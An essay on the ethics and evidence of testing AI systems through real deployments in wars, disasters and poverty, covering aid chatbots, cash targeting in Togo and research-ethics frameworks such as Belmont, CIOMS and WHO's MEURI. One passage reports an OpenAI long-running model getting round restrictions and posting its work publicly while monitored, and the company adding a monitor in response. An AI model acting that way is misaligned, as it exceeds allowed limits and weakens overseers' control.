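# Using real deployments in crises to test AI systems: ethics and evidence

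## What it means to test an AI system in a real emergency

A crisis deployment is the use of an AI system on real people or events during a war, disaster, epidemic, mass displacement or comparable emergency. *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (Beaty, 2024) reports that the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, has been building chatbots to answer displaced people's questions in El Salvador, Kenya, Greece and Italy. In 2020 Togo's government used a machine-learning model to choose which people in its poorest districts would receive emergency cash. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped design the programme and then evaluated it in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). According to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, Ukraine lets foreign firms, including a British start-up that builds AI software for drones, test their products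 at a proving ground or on the battlefield.

The IRC wants to know whether its chatbot's answers are accurate and safe, and refugees looking for a bed or a clinic would be the ones acting on a wrong answer. In Togo, it was unclear how well patterns of phone use could identify the poorest people, and those who received the money or missed out on it were mostly rural and very poor. The drone makers learn what works in combat, while soldiers who rely on the product and anyone near the target bear part of the risk.

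Deployment as testing means relying on a system's use in a real crisis, in whole or in part, to find out whether it works and is safe. "Testing" can mean many things, though. Annan (2026), who leads research and innovation at the IRC, writes in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* that people in crisis "should never be anyone's test case". The same essay describes years of testing AI in refugee camps and conflict zones. These statements are consistent only if some kinds of testing place far smaller demands on people than others.

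### From the benchmark to full use

The mildest kind of test is the laboratory benchmark, in which developers score a system on a fixed set of questions or tasks. It affects nobody in a crisis, except perhaps people whose records went into the data. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's immediate output from the longer-term consequences of people using it, and argue that benchmarks capture little beyond the output. For example, a benchmark can show that a chatbot names the right shelter, but not whether a frightened person understands the answer or trusts the next one too much.

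A simulation tests an AI system with imitation users or in an imitation environment, such as staff posing as clients or a virtual street for a driverless car. Only the testers are exposed to the system. A simulation can miss problems because it contains only what its designers thought to include. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. Microsoft ran user studies and stress tests on Tay before releasing it on Twitter in 2016, but withdrew it within 24 hours because users had found a weakness that the tests had missed and Tay was posting offensive material.

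In shadow running, the system works on live cases but nobody acts on its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British project in which software read real chest X-rays and clinicians could not see the results. Live cases reflect the true mix of patients and the working practices of the place where the system will run, which old training data may lack, as *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains. A wrong output hurts nobody, but patients' data still pass through a new system, and if staff look at the output only afterwards, correct warnings also go unread at the time. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review of medical AI in use, notes that healthcare lacks formal guidance on silent evaluation.

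In a supervised pilot, the system's output reaches people after a human has checked it. The IRC began this stage only after staff had spent six months scoring the chatbot's answers, and a person then checked every reply. Any errors the checker misses reach clients. Checkers are prone to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestions without enough scrutiny. Shadow running cannot measure this bias because nobody sees the suggestions.

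In full use, the system deals with people directly and its operators monitor what happens. ALMA, which the International Rescue Committee (2025) launched in November 2025, is close to full use. It is an assistant that offers refugees in the United States guidance over WhatsApp at any hour. Monitoring can help operators stop a fault sooner, but it doesn't help people the fault has already hurt.

Why would anyone move along this scale, if each step puts more on other people? Because each step usually teaches more. Gupta and colleagues write the trade-off as a formula:

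$$u(a) = E[IG(a)] - \sum_j w_j\,E[EH_j(a)] - E[cost(a)]$$

Here *a* is a possible test and *u* is its overall worth. *IG* is the information gained. *EH* is the ethical harm done during the test, counted separately for each value at stake, such as privacy or fairness. These values are numbered *j*, and *w* is each one's weight. The *E* means that all of these are forecasts made before anyone runs the test. The best test is the one with the highest *u*.

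Nobody has units for this subtraction, and Gupta and colleagues offer the formula as a way of organising thought. It helps to reveal two difficulties that matter in a crisis. First, the harm term averages over people, so two tests with the same total may differ greatly in whom they hurt. Second, the testing team or its regulator sets the weights, and they are seldom the ones at risk.

### Research, practice and the protection of subjects

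Medical researchers have had to decide when they may test things on people for much longer than AI developers have. A 1974 US law created a national commission on the subject, and the commission's *Belmont Report* of 1979 still supplies the basic vocabulary. It defines practice as interventions that aim solely at the well-being of an individual patient or client and "have a reasonable expectation of success". It defines research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and so contribute to generalisable knowledge, meaning knowledge that applies beyond the people it came from.

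The commission held that novelty alone does not turn practice into research. A doctor who departs from the usual treatment to help one patient is still practising medicine, although the commission wanted radically new procedures to be formally studied at an early stage. An activity that includes any research must be reviewed, even if it is also practice.

A chatbot pilot is a mixture of this kind. It helps the person who asks, and it produces scores that may decide whether people in other countries get the same tool. The definition of practice raises another problem, because an agency may want only to help and still have no good reason to expect that an untested system will. But the Belmont commission was writing about biomedical and behavioural work, and in a footnote it declined to set policy on "social experimentation", which could plausibly include a new way of choosing who gets emergency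 cash.

Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, call the commission's scheme a "segregation model" because it separates research from practice, but tests of AI systems are hard to sort this way. Local hospital governance teams approved the British X-ray project as a "service evaluation" because its output was hidden and could not affect care. Under the orthopaedic guide, which follows US rules, an ethics committee should review shadow running, usually by an expedited route. Nearly the same exercise can therefore count as research in one country and as routine quality control in another.

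The label matters because it brings requirements for ethics review and informed consent. An ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) is an independent group that must approve research on people before it starts. It asks whether the likely benefits justify the risks and whether the researchers need human subjects at all. Informed consent is voluntary agreement by someone who understands what the researchers will do, the risks and the alternatives. The Belmont Report divides it into information, comprehension and voluntariness, and consent is invalid if any of them is missing. If researchers get a signature by threatening to withdraw health care the person is entitled to, the consent isn't voluntary, however clear the form is.

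Two more terms, control group and randomised trial, concern the quality of the evidence. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people who use a camp's chatbot reach a clinic within a day. To judge whether the chatbot helped, an agency needs to know how many would have got there anyway. It can estimate that number from a control group, made up of comparable people who do not get the intervention. A randomised trial assigns people to the two groups by chance, so that the groups do not start out different in, for example, literacy or phone ownership. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out a six-stage path for a heart-drug model. The randomised trial comes after silent running and early clinical use and before long-term surveillance, so an agency that goes straight from a pilot to full use skips it.

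Control groups raise an ethical problem because some people go without the help being tested. Gupta and colleagues cite medical guidelines that allow a placebo, or dummy treatment, when no proven treatment exists or when patients face no more than brief discomfort or delay. Many people also dislike randomisation itself. For one week in 2012, Facebook randomly varied the news feeds of more than 600,000 users without telling them, and drew a public backlash. Some scholars replied that the critics had fallen for an illusion, in which people object to a random comparison of A with B but accept a company imposing either one on everyone, even if nobody knows which is better. The reply has some force, but it does not address the lack of consent.

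Research ethics also treats some people as vulnerable, meaning that others can too easily enrol or harm them without their free agreement. The Belmont commission noted that in the nineteenth century poor patients on hospital wards bore most of the burden of medical research, while private patients got most of the benefit. It also cited the Tuskegee study, in which researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor Black men in the rural United States and kept an effective treatment from them for years after it became generally available. Researchers who want to enrol vulnerable people must therefore show why they need those people in particular, beyond their being easy to reach.

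Mezinska, Kakuk and colleagues (2016), in *Research in disaster settings*, reviewed 14 sets of ethical guidelines for disaster research. The guidelines attribute vulnerability to injury and trauma, the political status of refugees, and poverty that predates the disaster. Several also caution that defining every survivor as vulnerable stereotypes people, and that most survivors can make their own decisions. Eight of the 14 warn of unrealistic expectations, including mistaking research for care. That mistake would be very easy to make with an aid agency's chatbot, because it looks like a help desk.

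### What a crisis changes

Mezinska and colleagues define disasters as events large enough to overwhelm local resources and usually require outside help. Most of the safeguards above depend on things that a disaster takes away.

A baseline survey or a full ethics review takes time, and people in an emergency need food meanwhile. Togo's government had no register of poor households and could not build one during a pandemic. Urgency is the best argument for trying an unproven tool, but it also leaves staff the least time to check what the tool does.

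People in a crisis also depend on whoever is helping them, and the agency that tests the tool may be the one that hands out the food. Annan acknowledges that these people have the least power to refuse a technology, contest its errors or walk away. This makes their consent less free and the evidence harder to interpret. If few people complain, the system may be working, or its users may be afraid of losing their aid.

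Records are often missing. Aiken and colleagues noted in 2022 that only half of the poorest countries had completed a census in the previous ten years. Without a list of who was there and how they were faring, an evaluator can count the people a system served but cannot easily count those it missed, because they don't appear in its logs.

Institutions may be weak or gone in an emergency. In Sudan, many international organisations have left, and volunteer networks called Emergency Response Rooms coordinate aid through WhatsApp groups, with some help from AI. The networks have assisted more than 11.5 million people since the civil war began in 2023, according to the journal Alternatives Humanitaires. It is hard to see which ethics committee would review a new tool there, or where people it harmed could complain.

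Conditions can change too, so a chatbot that gave good directions last week may send a family towards fighting today, a danger Beaty raised about the IRC's system. Evidence can also become outdated. The Togo model lost accuracy when either the model or its phone data was about 18 months old.

### Acute emergencies and lasting scarcity

People use the word "crisis" for both acute emergencies and lasting scarcity, but some practices that are excusable in one are not excusable in the other. In an acute emergency, such as an earthquake or a new outbreak, need jumps within days or weeks. A rural clinic that has been short of doctors for twenty years suffers from lasting scarcity.

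In an acute emergency, the argument for skipping a safeguard is that there is no time for it. That argument doesn't apply to the rural clinic, which could wait for a committee to meet and a trial to run. The usual case for using an unproven system there is that patients would otherwise get nothing. This may well be true, but it doesn't explain why they would get nothing, or whether they will be able to afford the system once testing ends. The Belmont commission thought it unfair to prefer people who depend on public health care as research subjects if better-off people are the likely beneficiaries. The ethics of medical research in low-income countries has had to address both acute emergencies and long-term lack of care, so its arguments carry over to AI.

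Many places face an emergency and scarcity at once. The pandemic hit Togo, for example, where more than half the people live below the international poverty line. An emergency can also become lasting scarcity. The US aid agency USAID cancelled roughly 83% of its grants in 2025, and other donor governments then made cuts too. The International Rescue Committee describes the cuts as "not temporary", with health facilities and classrooms closing. An agency may bring in an AI system under emergency rules to cover such a gap, then keep using it for years.

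### The questions in dispute

Judging any crisis deployment requires asking whether the evidence is valid and who bears the risk of producing it. Valid evidence justifies a claim about how often, and how badly, the system harms people in that use. A deployment can do well on one question and badly on the other. A closely supervised pilot can keep everyone safe and prove very little, while a large trial can prove a great deal by exposing to risk people who had no real choice about joining.

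Some people want to learn from deploying AI in emergencies. Annan, one of them, argues that because need is rising while aid shrinks, humanitarian organisations should be among the earliest users of AI, with evaluation and human checks at every step. Others hold that such a deployment is research, whatever the agency calls it, and that the people affected should get the same protections as research subjects. A stricter view is that AI should not be tested on people in crisis at all. A fourth view is that testing is acceptable if it meets conditions fixed in advance.

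## The case for learning from deployment in crises

Annan is not alone in wanting to learn from real use, and other writers have supplied further reasons for it. Put together in its strongest form, the argument runs:

1. Hundreds of millions of people need help, and the money to help them is shrinking.
2. Delay also kills. If a tool works, people suffer or die while agencies wait for better evidence.
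3. Some failures appear only when real people use a system for real purposes.
4. If developers leave people in crisis out of testing, those people will later receive tools that nobody checked for them.
5. Many aid workers already use AI without rules or measurement, so an agency that refuses to deploy it does not keep it out.
6. Therefore, aid agencies have a duty to deploy AI carefully in crises and to measure what happens.

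According to this argument, agencies have a duty to use AI, not just permission. An agency that avoids AI would therefore be failing the people it serves, even if avoiding it feels prudent.

### Need and the cost of waiting

Annan puts the number of people who need assistance at almost 260 million and writes that aid has shrunk by 25% since 2024. The International Rescue Committee's *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* puts the number at nearly 240 million, so the count is imprecise, but nobody seriously disputes the scale. The ICRC's *We Can Adapt to Anything, But Not to War* (2026), drawing on research in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, South Sudan and Ukraine, describes aid workers struggling to meet even the most basic needs as resources dwindle.

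Annan concludes that agencies must find ways to help more people for less money, and she thinks AI is one of them. In Nigeria, an AI mentor called aprendIA coaches teachers over WhatsApp at an estimated $0.20 per child. In Somalia, the IRC plans to use AI and satellite images to find children missing from census records so that health workers can vaccinate them. Annan says this could cut the cost per child by 25% and find 10 to 20% more children.

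These figures are weaker support than they look. Annan writes that impact is the benchmark that matters, but the Nigerian figure is a cost and the Somali figures are forecasts for a pilot that had not started. The International Rescue Committee's own account of its AI work is franker, saying that "the jury is still out" on its current programmes.

American hospitals provide the best example of deadly delay. *An ethics framework for a learning health care system* (Faden, Kass and colleagues, 2013) describes a programme to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors place in large veins. The programme had saved thousands of lives, yet worries about research ethics oversight almost halted its expansion. About 30,000 people a year were dying unnecessarily of these infections in the United States, but few people demanded oversight of those deaths.

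But the infection programme was already known to work. With an untested tool, the cost of delay depends on the odds. Suppose an AI triage system would save 100 lives a month if it works and cost 40 lives a month if it misleads staff, and let *p* be the chance that it works. The expected number of lives lost by waiting a month is then

$$100p - 40(1-p)$$

If *p* is 0.5, waiting loses 30 lives, and if *p* is 0.2, waiting saves 12. The break-even point is about 0.29. An agency that doesn't know *p* cannot tell whether waiting will save or lose lives, and its most urgent job is to find out. Urgency is therefore a reason to deploy tools that probably work and to do fast research on the rest.

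### Failures that appear only in use

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, releases a system, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one. It calls this practice iterative deployment and bases it on the idea that real use reveals what tests miss. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, developers could learn little from releasing today's systems and should treat them with outsized caution. OpenAI took this cautious approach when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of malicious use.

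OpenAI now expects a continuous series of gradually more useful systems. Each one is similar enough to the next for lessons to carry over, and society gets time to adapt. In that world, the company writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This reasoning depends on the steps being small, because a large step could do serious damage before anyone learned from it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) restates the case for learning from deployment, after problems with a model that works alone for long periods. While staff were using it under monitoring, the model got round restrictions in ways that earlier tests had not captured, and once posted its work on a public website. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and added a monitor that follows the whole course of the model's work, because steps that each look acceptable can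 add up to something nobody would approve. OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations, found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and restored limited access.

This is good evidence that using a system reveals failures that tests miss, but it doesn't show that systems should be used in a crisis to find them. OpenAI's testers were its own employees, who did not depend on the model for food or shelter. When risks are high, the company says it may limit a system to trusted users or constrained environments. Aid agencies following the same approach would start with the people best able to spot a failure and recover from it, who are rarely refugees.

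Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, argued that the doctrine subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, as Fortune (2025) reported. That burden of proof would be especially hard on people in a crisis, because where nobody keeps good records, proof of harm comes late or never, and a harmful system could run for a long time.

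Some failures, though, are specific to the place where a system is used. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, has lost many drivers on dangerous routes and wants a truck that a person can steer from a safe distance with the help of AI. *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (Geo News, 2026) describes tests in Germany and a field trial planned for Uganda in 2028. Engineers can test the steering in Germany, but they can't easily recreate a crowd of desperately hungry people swarming the truck. Armin Wedler, who coordinates the project, already considers that situation too dangerous for an autonomous vehicle and insists on keeping a human in control. The engineers did not need to endanger a crowd to learn this, so the field trial can concentrate on what they could not learn in Germany.

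### People missing from the evidence

Keeping people out of research can hurt them. Faden and colleagues note that pregnant women often respond differently to medicines, but that researchers rarely study their health needs because of worries about the fetus. Doctors must therefore treat chronic illness in pregnancy with very little evidence. The women still risk untested treatments, and nobody learns much from the results.

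People in crisis could end up in the same position with AI. The IRC's clients speak dozens of languages, some of them scarce in training data, and many have old phones and poor connections. A chatbot that works well for an English speaker in a city may fail them, and they may end up using it anyway once it is a cheap commercial product.

Seita (2026) wrote the PLOS Medicine editorial *World Humanitarian Day* and works in the health department of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestine refugees. He argues that research in general may be needed even more in a crisis than in a stable country. Aid organisations have to divide scarce staff, medicines and vaccines while health threats and populations shift, and they often have little evidence to guide them. *Evolving crises and unprecedented need* (2025), a comment in The Lancet Global Health, also warns against overlooking health research in humanitarian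 settings.

Seita's main example is from Gaza, where UNRWA began looking for malnourished children in 2024 and giving them therapeutic food. Health workers at 16 health centres and 78 medical points measured children's upper arms as part of ordinary care, taking over 265,000 measurements of more than 220,000 children during the war. Researchers in Jordan cleaned and analysed the data, and Johns Hopkins University provided scientific guidance and oversight. The results informed the aid response as they came in, and The Lancet later published the study.

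Seita concedes that the study was imperfect. He wants journals to keep their standards but recognise that rigorous research can take different forms where conventional designs are impossible or unethical. The Gaza study supports his argument because its design suited its question. UNRWA needed a great many consistent measurements to learn how malnutrition was changing among the children it saw, but it did not need a control group. Counting alone will not usually show whether a new AI system prevents deaths, because that is a question about cause and effect.

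The Gaza team also used a familiar measurement rather than trying an unproven technology on the children. Another of Seita's examples posed even less risk to patients because the researchers tested insulin, not people. They showed that several types of insulin stay stable in fluctuating tropical temperatures, which helps clinics without reliable refrigeration. Seita's editorial makes a strong case for research in crises, but research is different from deployment.

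*Strengthening the evidence base for health programming in humanitarian crises* (Science, 2014) recommends that research in crises concentrate on questions that evidence from calmer places cannot answer, and that researchers find ethical ways to learn what happens without the intervention. By the first recommendation, an agency should test a chatbot's grasp of a displaced community's language with people who speak it, but would have much less reason to use them to find out whether the software crashes.

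### A duty to help others learn

Faden and colleagues argue that research is part of what patients and clinicians owe each other. They propose a learning health care system, in which hospitals continually study their own care and change it in response. They reject the sharp line that the Belmont commission drew between research and practice. According to the Hastings Center's *Experts Propose Overhaul of Ethics Oversight of Research* (2013), one of the group was the main architect of the framework they wanted to replace.

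They replace that line with seven obligations. Four protect people in the present: respect patients' rights and dignity, respect clinicians' judgement, give each patient the best care, and avoid imposing non-medical burdens, such as a loss of privacy. A fifth requires health systems to reduce unjust inequalities. The other two require clinicians and institutions to pursue learning, and patients to contribute to it.

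The patients' duty rests on reciprocity. Today's patients get better care because doctors learned from earlier patients' information, so they should help others in the same way. Paying for care doesn't fulfil this duty, because money cannot replace the information. Patients should normally accept a review of anonymised records, for example, if the data are secure and the review is likely to improve care. But they have no obligation to join a randomised trial of a new device, and researchers may enrol them only with their express consent.

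An untested chatbot that tells a refugee where to find a doctor is much closer to the new device than to the review of records. The framework also includes a presumption against learning activities whose harms fall disproportionately on disadvantaged people. The argument from reciprocity depends on patients belonging to a system that will benefit them in return, but a family that spends three weeks in a transit camp may never see the improved version.

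The duty on institutions applies much better to aid. An agency that uses AI controls the logs, the staff and the follow-up, so it can learn and has little excuse not to. Califf, Faden and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges in the Ethics and Implementation of Learning Health Care Systems*, emphasise pragmatic trials, which are clinical trials run under real-world conditions. Switching a system on and watching it would fall well short of such a trial.

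### The AI that aid workers already use

Agencies may no longer be able to choose whether AI enters their work, though the discussion so far assumes they can. In *The Risks of Saying No to AI in Global Development* (2026), Loksan Harley, who advises development organisations on AI, argues that a ban only makes staff hide their use, which leaves agencies unable to see or manage the risks. *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* calls AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity" and treats its presence as settled.

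In a survey with 2,539 respondents in 144 countries and territories, seven in ten humanitarian workers used AI daily or weekly, while fewer than a quarter of their organisations had a formal policy. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy reported these figures in *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025), which it produced with Data Friendly Space, a non-profit that owns an AI platform for aid work. Harley and Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala, in *How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research*, both cite these figures.

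The policy figure has been repeated slightly inaccurately. It is the share of survey respondents, 22%, who said their organisation had a formal policy. The share of organisations with one is unknown, because many respondents may work for the same large agency and some may not know its policies. The researchers also recruited through their own networks, including users of an online learning platform, and they acknowledge that this probably favoured people who are comfortable with technology. The true rate of AI use among aid workers is likely to be lower than the survey found.

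A follow-up in January 2026 drew 1,729 responses, again from people who chose to take part. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) found that 75% of respondents used AI daily or weekly, while 23% reported a formal policy and 45% reported no policy. Local organisations had the most daily users, but only 13% of their respondents reported a policy, compared with 39% in UN agencies. About 30% of AI users had begun using agents, which take actions on a person's behalf. Even though the sample is skewed, a lot of AI use in aid very likely happens without formal rules.

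Most of agencies' existing AI use is office work, such as editing, translating and summarising, but it can still hurt people. Edwards and colleagues report that an Austrian Red Cross unit found invented details in AI summaries of conditions in asylum seekers' home countries, and staff had to correct them. Existing use is a good reason to measure that use, which an agency can do by checking a sample of its staff's AI-assisted documents for errors. It can also write a policy and train its staff. It can do all of this without giving refugees a chatbot.

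The problem also exists outside crises. In a survey of American nonprofits by NTEN and the Bridgespan Group, about 74% of respondents used AI at least weekly, but only 39% of executives said their organisation had written guidance, according to Nonprofit Brief's *Nonprofit AI Use Is Outrunning Nonprofit AI Rules* (2026).

### Finding out without making test cases

Annan reconciles the duty to deploy with her rule that people in crisis should never be test cases, although the two seem to conflict. She asks "what it takes to find out safely" rather than whether AI could help. The IRC has a team that tries to break tools before they are launched. It had staff check every reply from its Signpost chatbot and kept the most sensitive questions away from the model. It also publishes its failures so that other agencies can avoid repeating them.

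On this reading, a test case is someone who suffers a tool's errors so that an agency can discover them. The IRC has its staff look for the errors instead, and the reconciliation holds as long as they catch them. It is harder to sustain when a system answers people directly. The IRC says its systems should do so only when "proven reliable", but if some failures appear only in real use, earlier tests cannot fully prove reliability, and some clients will encounter failures the tests missed. The IRC can limit how many people are exposed, as it did when it started aprendIA with about 400 teachers before expanding to 4,700, but it cannot reduce that number to zero.

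Annan's limit is therefore better read as a requirement to make the remaining risk small than as a literal ban. The limit also weakens the argument's conclusion. Agencies have a duty to find out whether AI can help people in crisis, and to measure the AI they already use. But they have no duty to deploy a particular tool until there is good reason to think it will help, and great need is not a reason to think so.

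## The view that such deployments are research and owe its protections

Annan asks what it takes to find out safely whether AI can help. The long-standing answer in medicine is that anyone who tries something on people to learn from it is doing research, and must satisfy the rules of research before starting. Applied to AI, this means that a deployment meant to produce knowledge for use elsewhere is research, whatever its operators call it, and that an emergency does not lower the standard. The people who developed this view were writing about drugs and vaccines, so it matters how well their reasoning applies to software.

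The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNESCO founded in 1949, published its *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* in 2016. The guidelines define research much as the Belmont Report does, by its aim of producing generalisable knowledge. Gathering the information behind a theory counts as research, as does proposing the theory. An agency that scores a health chatbot in one camp to decide whether to use it in three other countries is therefore probably doing research, even if nobody on the team is a scientist.

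The guidelines cover only health, so they apply to a tool that triages patients but not to a model that picks households for emergency cash. Extending them to the second case means reasoning by analogy, which seems fair. A wrong decision about food can hurt a family as badly as a wrong dose, and CIOMS's working group acknowledged that there is no clear distinction between the ethics of health research and that of social science or public health surveillance.

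### The conditions for research in a disaster

Guideline 20 deals with disasters and disease outbreaks. It starts from a duty to do research, because there is little evidence on how to limit the harm disasters do to health. But the first obligation is to help the people affected. Research and relief often rely on the same staff and infrastructure, and a study must not unduly compromise the response. The IRC's staff spent six months scoring chatbot answers. In the first weeks after an earthquake, time spent on such scoring would have been taken from relief work.

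The guideline then sets eight conditions, one of which is that a study must be able to produce valid results while circumstances change quickly. CIOMS treats this as an ethical rule as well as a scientific one, because an invalid study has no social value and nobody should run it, however low the risk. Researchers don't have to use a randomised trial, and they must consider designs that work faster or give more people access to a promising treatment, as long as the results remain valid. An agency that switched on a chatbot and only counted messages would fail this condition, because message counts don't measure whether the answers helped or hurt anyone.

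The research must also respond to the needs or priorities of the people affected, and it must be impossible to do outside a disaster. Many AI pilots would struggle to meet the second condition. Staff in an office can find out whether a chatbot invents clinic addresses, though not how people under shelling act on its answers.

Researchers must select participants fairly, justify targeting or excluding any group, and distribute the burdens and benefits equitably. When experimental drugs are scarce, well-connected patients may get them first. CIOMS forbids this, but accepts that front-line workers may have priority because they take risks and can help others. Software is seldom scarce in this way, so the more likely unfairness with AI is that poorer people get the machine while others get a human adviser.

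Another condition is a realistic assessment of risks and benefits, especially early in a product's development. People facing a deadly infection will often accept high risks, so researchers have to be honest about the odds. They must involve communities in planning the study. They must get each participant's informed consent, even from people under duress, unless the study qualifies for a waiver. CIOMS wants them to stress the difference between research and aid when they ask for consent. They must also publish the results, share the data, and make anything that works available to the affected communities.

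To make all this workable in an emergency, the guideline changes the procedure but keeps the principles. Ethics committees can screen draft study plans before a disaster, carry out a quick first review when it strikes, and continue their oversight afterwards. Approving a generic plan in advance saves time, but the actual study still needs review. This would suit aid agencies well, because an agency that wants to try a chatbot in the next earthquake probably knows that already and could submit a draft now.

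### Poor settings and the Declaration of Helsinki

Guideline 2 applies wherever resources are so limited that people may be vulnerable to exploitation by researchers or sponsors from wealthier communities. This can include a poor district of a rich country. Ethical standards there must be at least as strict as elsewhere. Sponsors and researchers must show that the study addresses local health needs or priorities, consult the community, help build local research capacity, and make every effort to supply the resulting product or knowledge as soon as possible. Products must also be reasonably priced. Fairness sometimes requires more, such as investing in local health infrastructure.

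A study violates the CIOMS guideline if the knowledge it produces is mainly for the benefit of populations other than the one studied. CIOMS allows an exception when one burdened population takes part in research out of solidarity with another. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, for example, researchers ran early vaccine studies in low-resource communities that had no Ebola, to help communities that did. A software company that tests a product in a camp to sell it to hospitals in rich countries could not use this exception.

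Guideline 2 also applies to low-resource settings that are not in a disaster, which Guideline 20 does not cover. The rural clinic that has lacked doctors for twenty years is one such setting, so Guideline 2 requires that the research address its patients' needs and that the product be shared with them.

The World Medical Association, an international body of doctors' associations, revised its Declaration of Helsinki in 2024. The new text acknowledges that an emergency may create an urgent need for knowledge and interventions, but adds that "it remains essential to uphold the ethical principles in this Declaration". A comparison of the 2013 and 2024 versions by DGHO, the German society for haematology and medical oncology, shows that this sentence is new. The Declaration also holds that the purposes of research can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual participants.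 It settles the principle but gives a committee little help in deciding what to do in the next two days, so the committee also needs the procedures in Guideline 20.

### Why urgency raises the cost of a weak study

In April 2020, the ethicists Alex John London and Jonathan Kimmelman published *Against pandemic research exceptionalism* in Science. They use "exceptionalism" to mean making exceptions to established standards of research design, ethics and reporting because of a crisis. Many of the first COVID-19 studies had poor designs or biased reports, and hundreds more followed. Simmons (2020), in *COVID-19 Treatments*, reports London and Kimmelman's argument that urgency and scarcity "heighten the responsibility" of researchers to coordinate and maintain standards.

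They trace the problem to three assumptions, which appear in Technology Networks' *Is Research Quality Being Compromised During the COVID-19 Pandemic?* One is that some evidence now, even if flawed, is better than stronger evidence later. Kimmelman replies that flawed evidence can delay the stronger kind, because people who believe a drug works are reluctant to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. He adds that most treatments that look promising in small early reports turn out to be ineffective or unsafe when tested rigorously.

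Some arithmetic shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that one in ten candidate treatments works, and that a study reports success for 80% of the treatments that work. Let *f* be the share of useless treatments for which it also reports success. The chance that a reported success is real is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + f \times 0.9}$$

In a rigorous trial where *f* is 5%, the chance that a reported success is real is 64%. In a weak study where *f* is 30%, it falls to about 23%, so more than three in four reported successes are false. These numbers are invented, but the chance generally falls as *f* rises. In calm times, a false success might go unused until someone checks it, but in an emergency, health officials may act on it within days, using staff and money they cannot spare.

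Another assumption is that randomisation or a placebo conflicts with a clinician's duty of care. The usual reply is that if experts don't know which option is better, nobody is knowingly giving a patient the worse one. London and Kimmelman also reject the assumption that researchers and sponsors may organise studies however they like. Separate small studies compete for the same patients and test almost the same idea, and with enough of them, some will look positive by chance.

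Their remedy is to test several treatments in one trial with a shared control group. Testing five treatments in separate trials, with 500 people in each group, requires 5,000 people, while a joint trial requires 3,000 because it has six groups instead of ten. Aid agencies piloting separate chatbots in separate camps have the same problem and could do the same.

London and Kimmelman want every study to meet five conditions: it should be important, rigorously designed, honestly analyzed, promptly and completely reported, and feasible. Their argument is strongest when a good study is feasible. When it isn't, a careful record of what happened may be the best evidence available. But their argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that a crisis makes rigorous research impossible. This is harder to prove for software, because a program can randomly assign users to different versions at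 almost no cost, although finding out what happened to those users afterwards is expensive.

### Monitored emergency use

WHO has a framework for when research cannot start immediately, called monitored emergency use of unregistered and experimental interventions (MEURI). It dates from the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, when two American medical missionaries received an experimental antibody treatment, followed by a Spanish missionary and two Liberian doctors. There were no ethical criteria or protocol for deciding who would get the very small supply, and no standard set of data for judging whether the treatment worked.

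WHO convened a panel that August, and a second panel coined the term MEURI in October. The term was meant to replace "compassionate use", which does not always carry a duty to monitor patients or add to the evidence. Use of unproven treatments surged during the COVID-19 pandemic, and many were given without regard to the framework. *Emergency use of unproven clinical interventions outside clinical trials* (Mastroleo, Upshur and colleagues, 2022) sets out WHO's updated version, which has twelve criteria.

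| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. Public health emergency | A competent authority has declared one, and nobody is using it as a pretext to avoid oversight or a feasible trial. |
| 2. No proven intervention | Nothing proven exists, or what exists is unsatisfactory. |
| 3. Research cannot start immediately | A regulator or other relevant authority decides this. |
| 4. Scientific support | A qualified scientific committee finds supporting data, at least from laboratory or animal studies, and a favourable balance of benefit and risk. |
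| 5. Effective use of resources | The use does not delay necessary research or divert resources from effective care. |
| 6. Review and approval | The national authority and a qualified ethics committee approve the use. |
| 7. Minimised risks | A specific plan limits the risks to recipients and to third parties. |
| 8. Responsible transition | A plan sets out how recipients will move into research or ordinary care. |
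| 9. Fair access | Authorities allocate scarce supplies without regard to wealth, fame or migration status. |
| 10. Informed consent | Each recipient or an authorised representative agrees, and health workers cannot waive this. |
| 11. Community engagement | Officials and health workers are open about uncertainty and do not oversell the intervention. |
| 12. Monitoring and data | Responsible parties track safety and efficacy, and share the results promptly. |

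Two WHO decisions from the COVID-19 pandemic show how the criteria work. Countries that routinely gave newborns the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis had reported fewer COVID-19 cases, but they differed from other countries in their populations and testing rates. WHO judged that there was no evidence the vaccine protected against COVID-19 and did not recommend it for that use. It also warned that diverting supplies could leave newborns exposed to tuberculosis. WHO was more permissive about blood plasma from recovered patients. It strongly recommended randomised trials, then structured observational studies where randomisation was infeasible. If neither was possible, WHO said, doctors should document what happened to their patients and store blood samples for later study.

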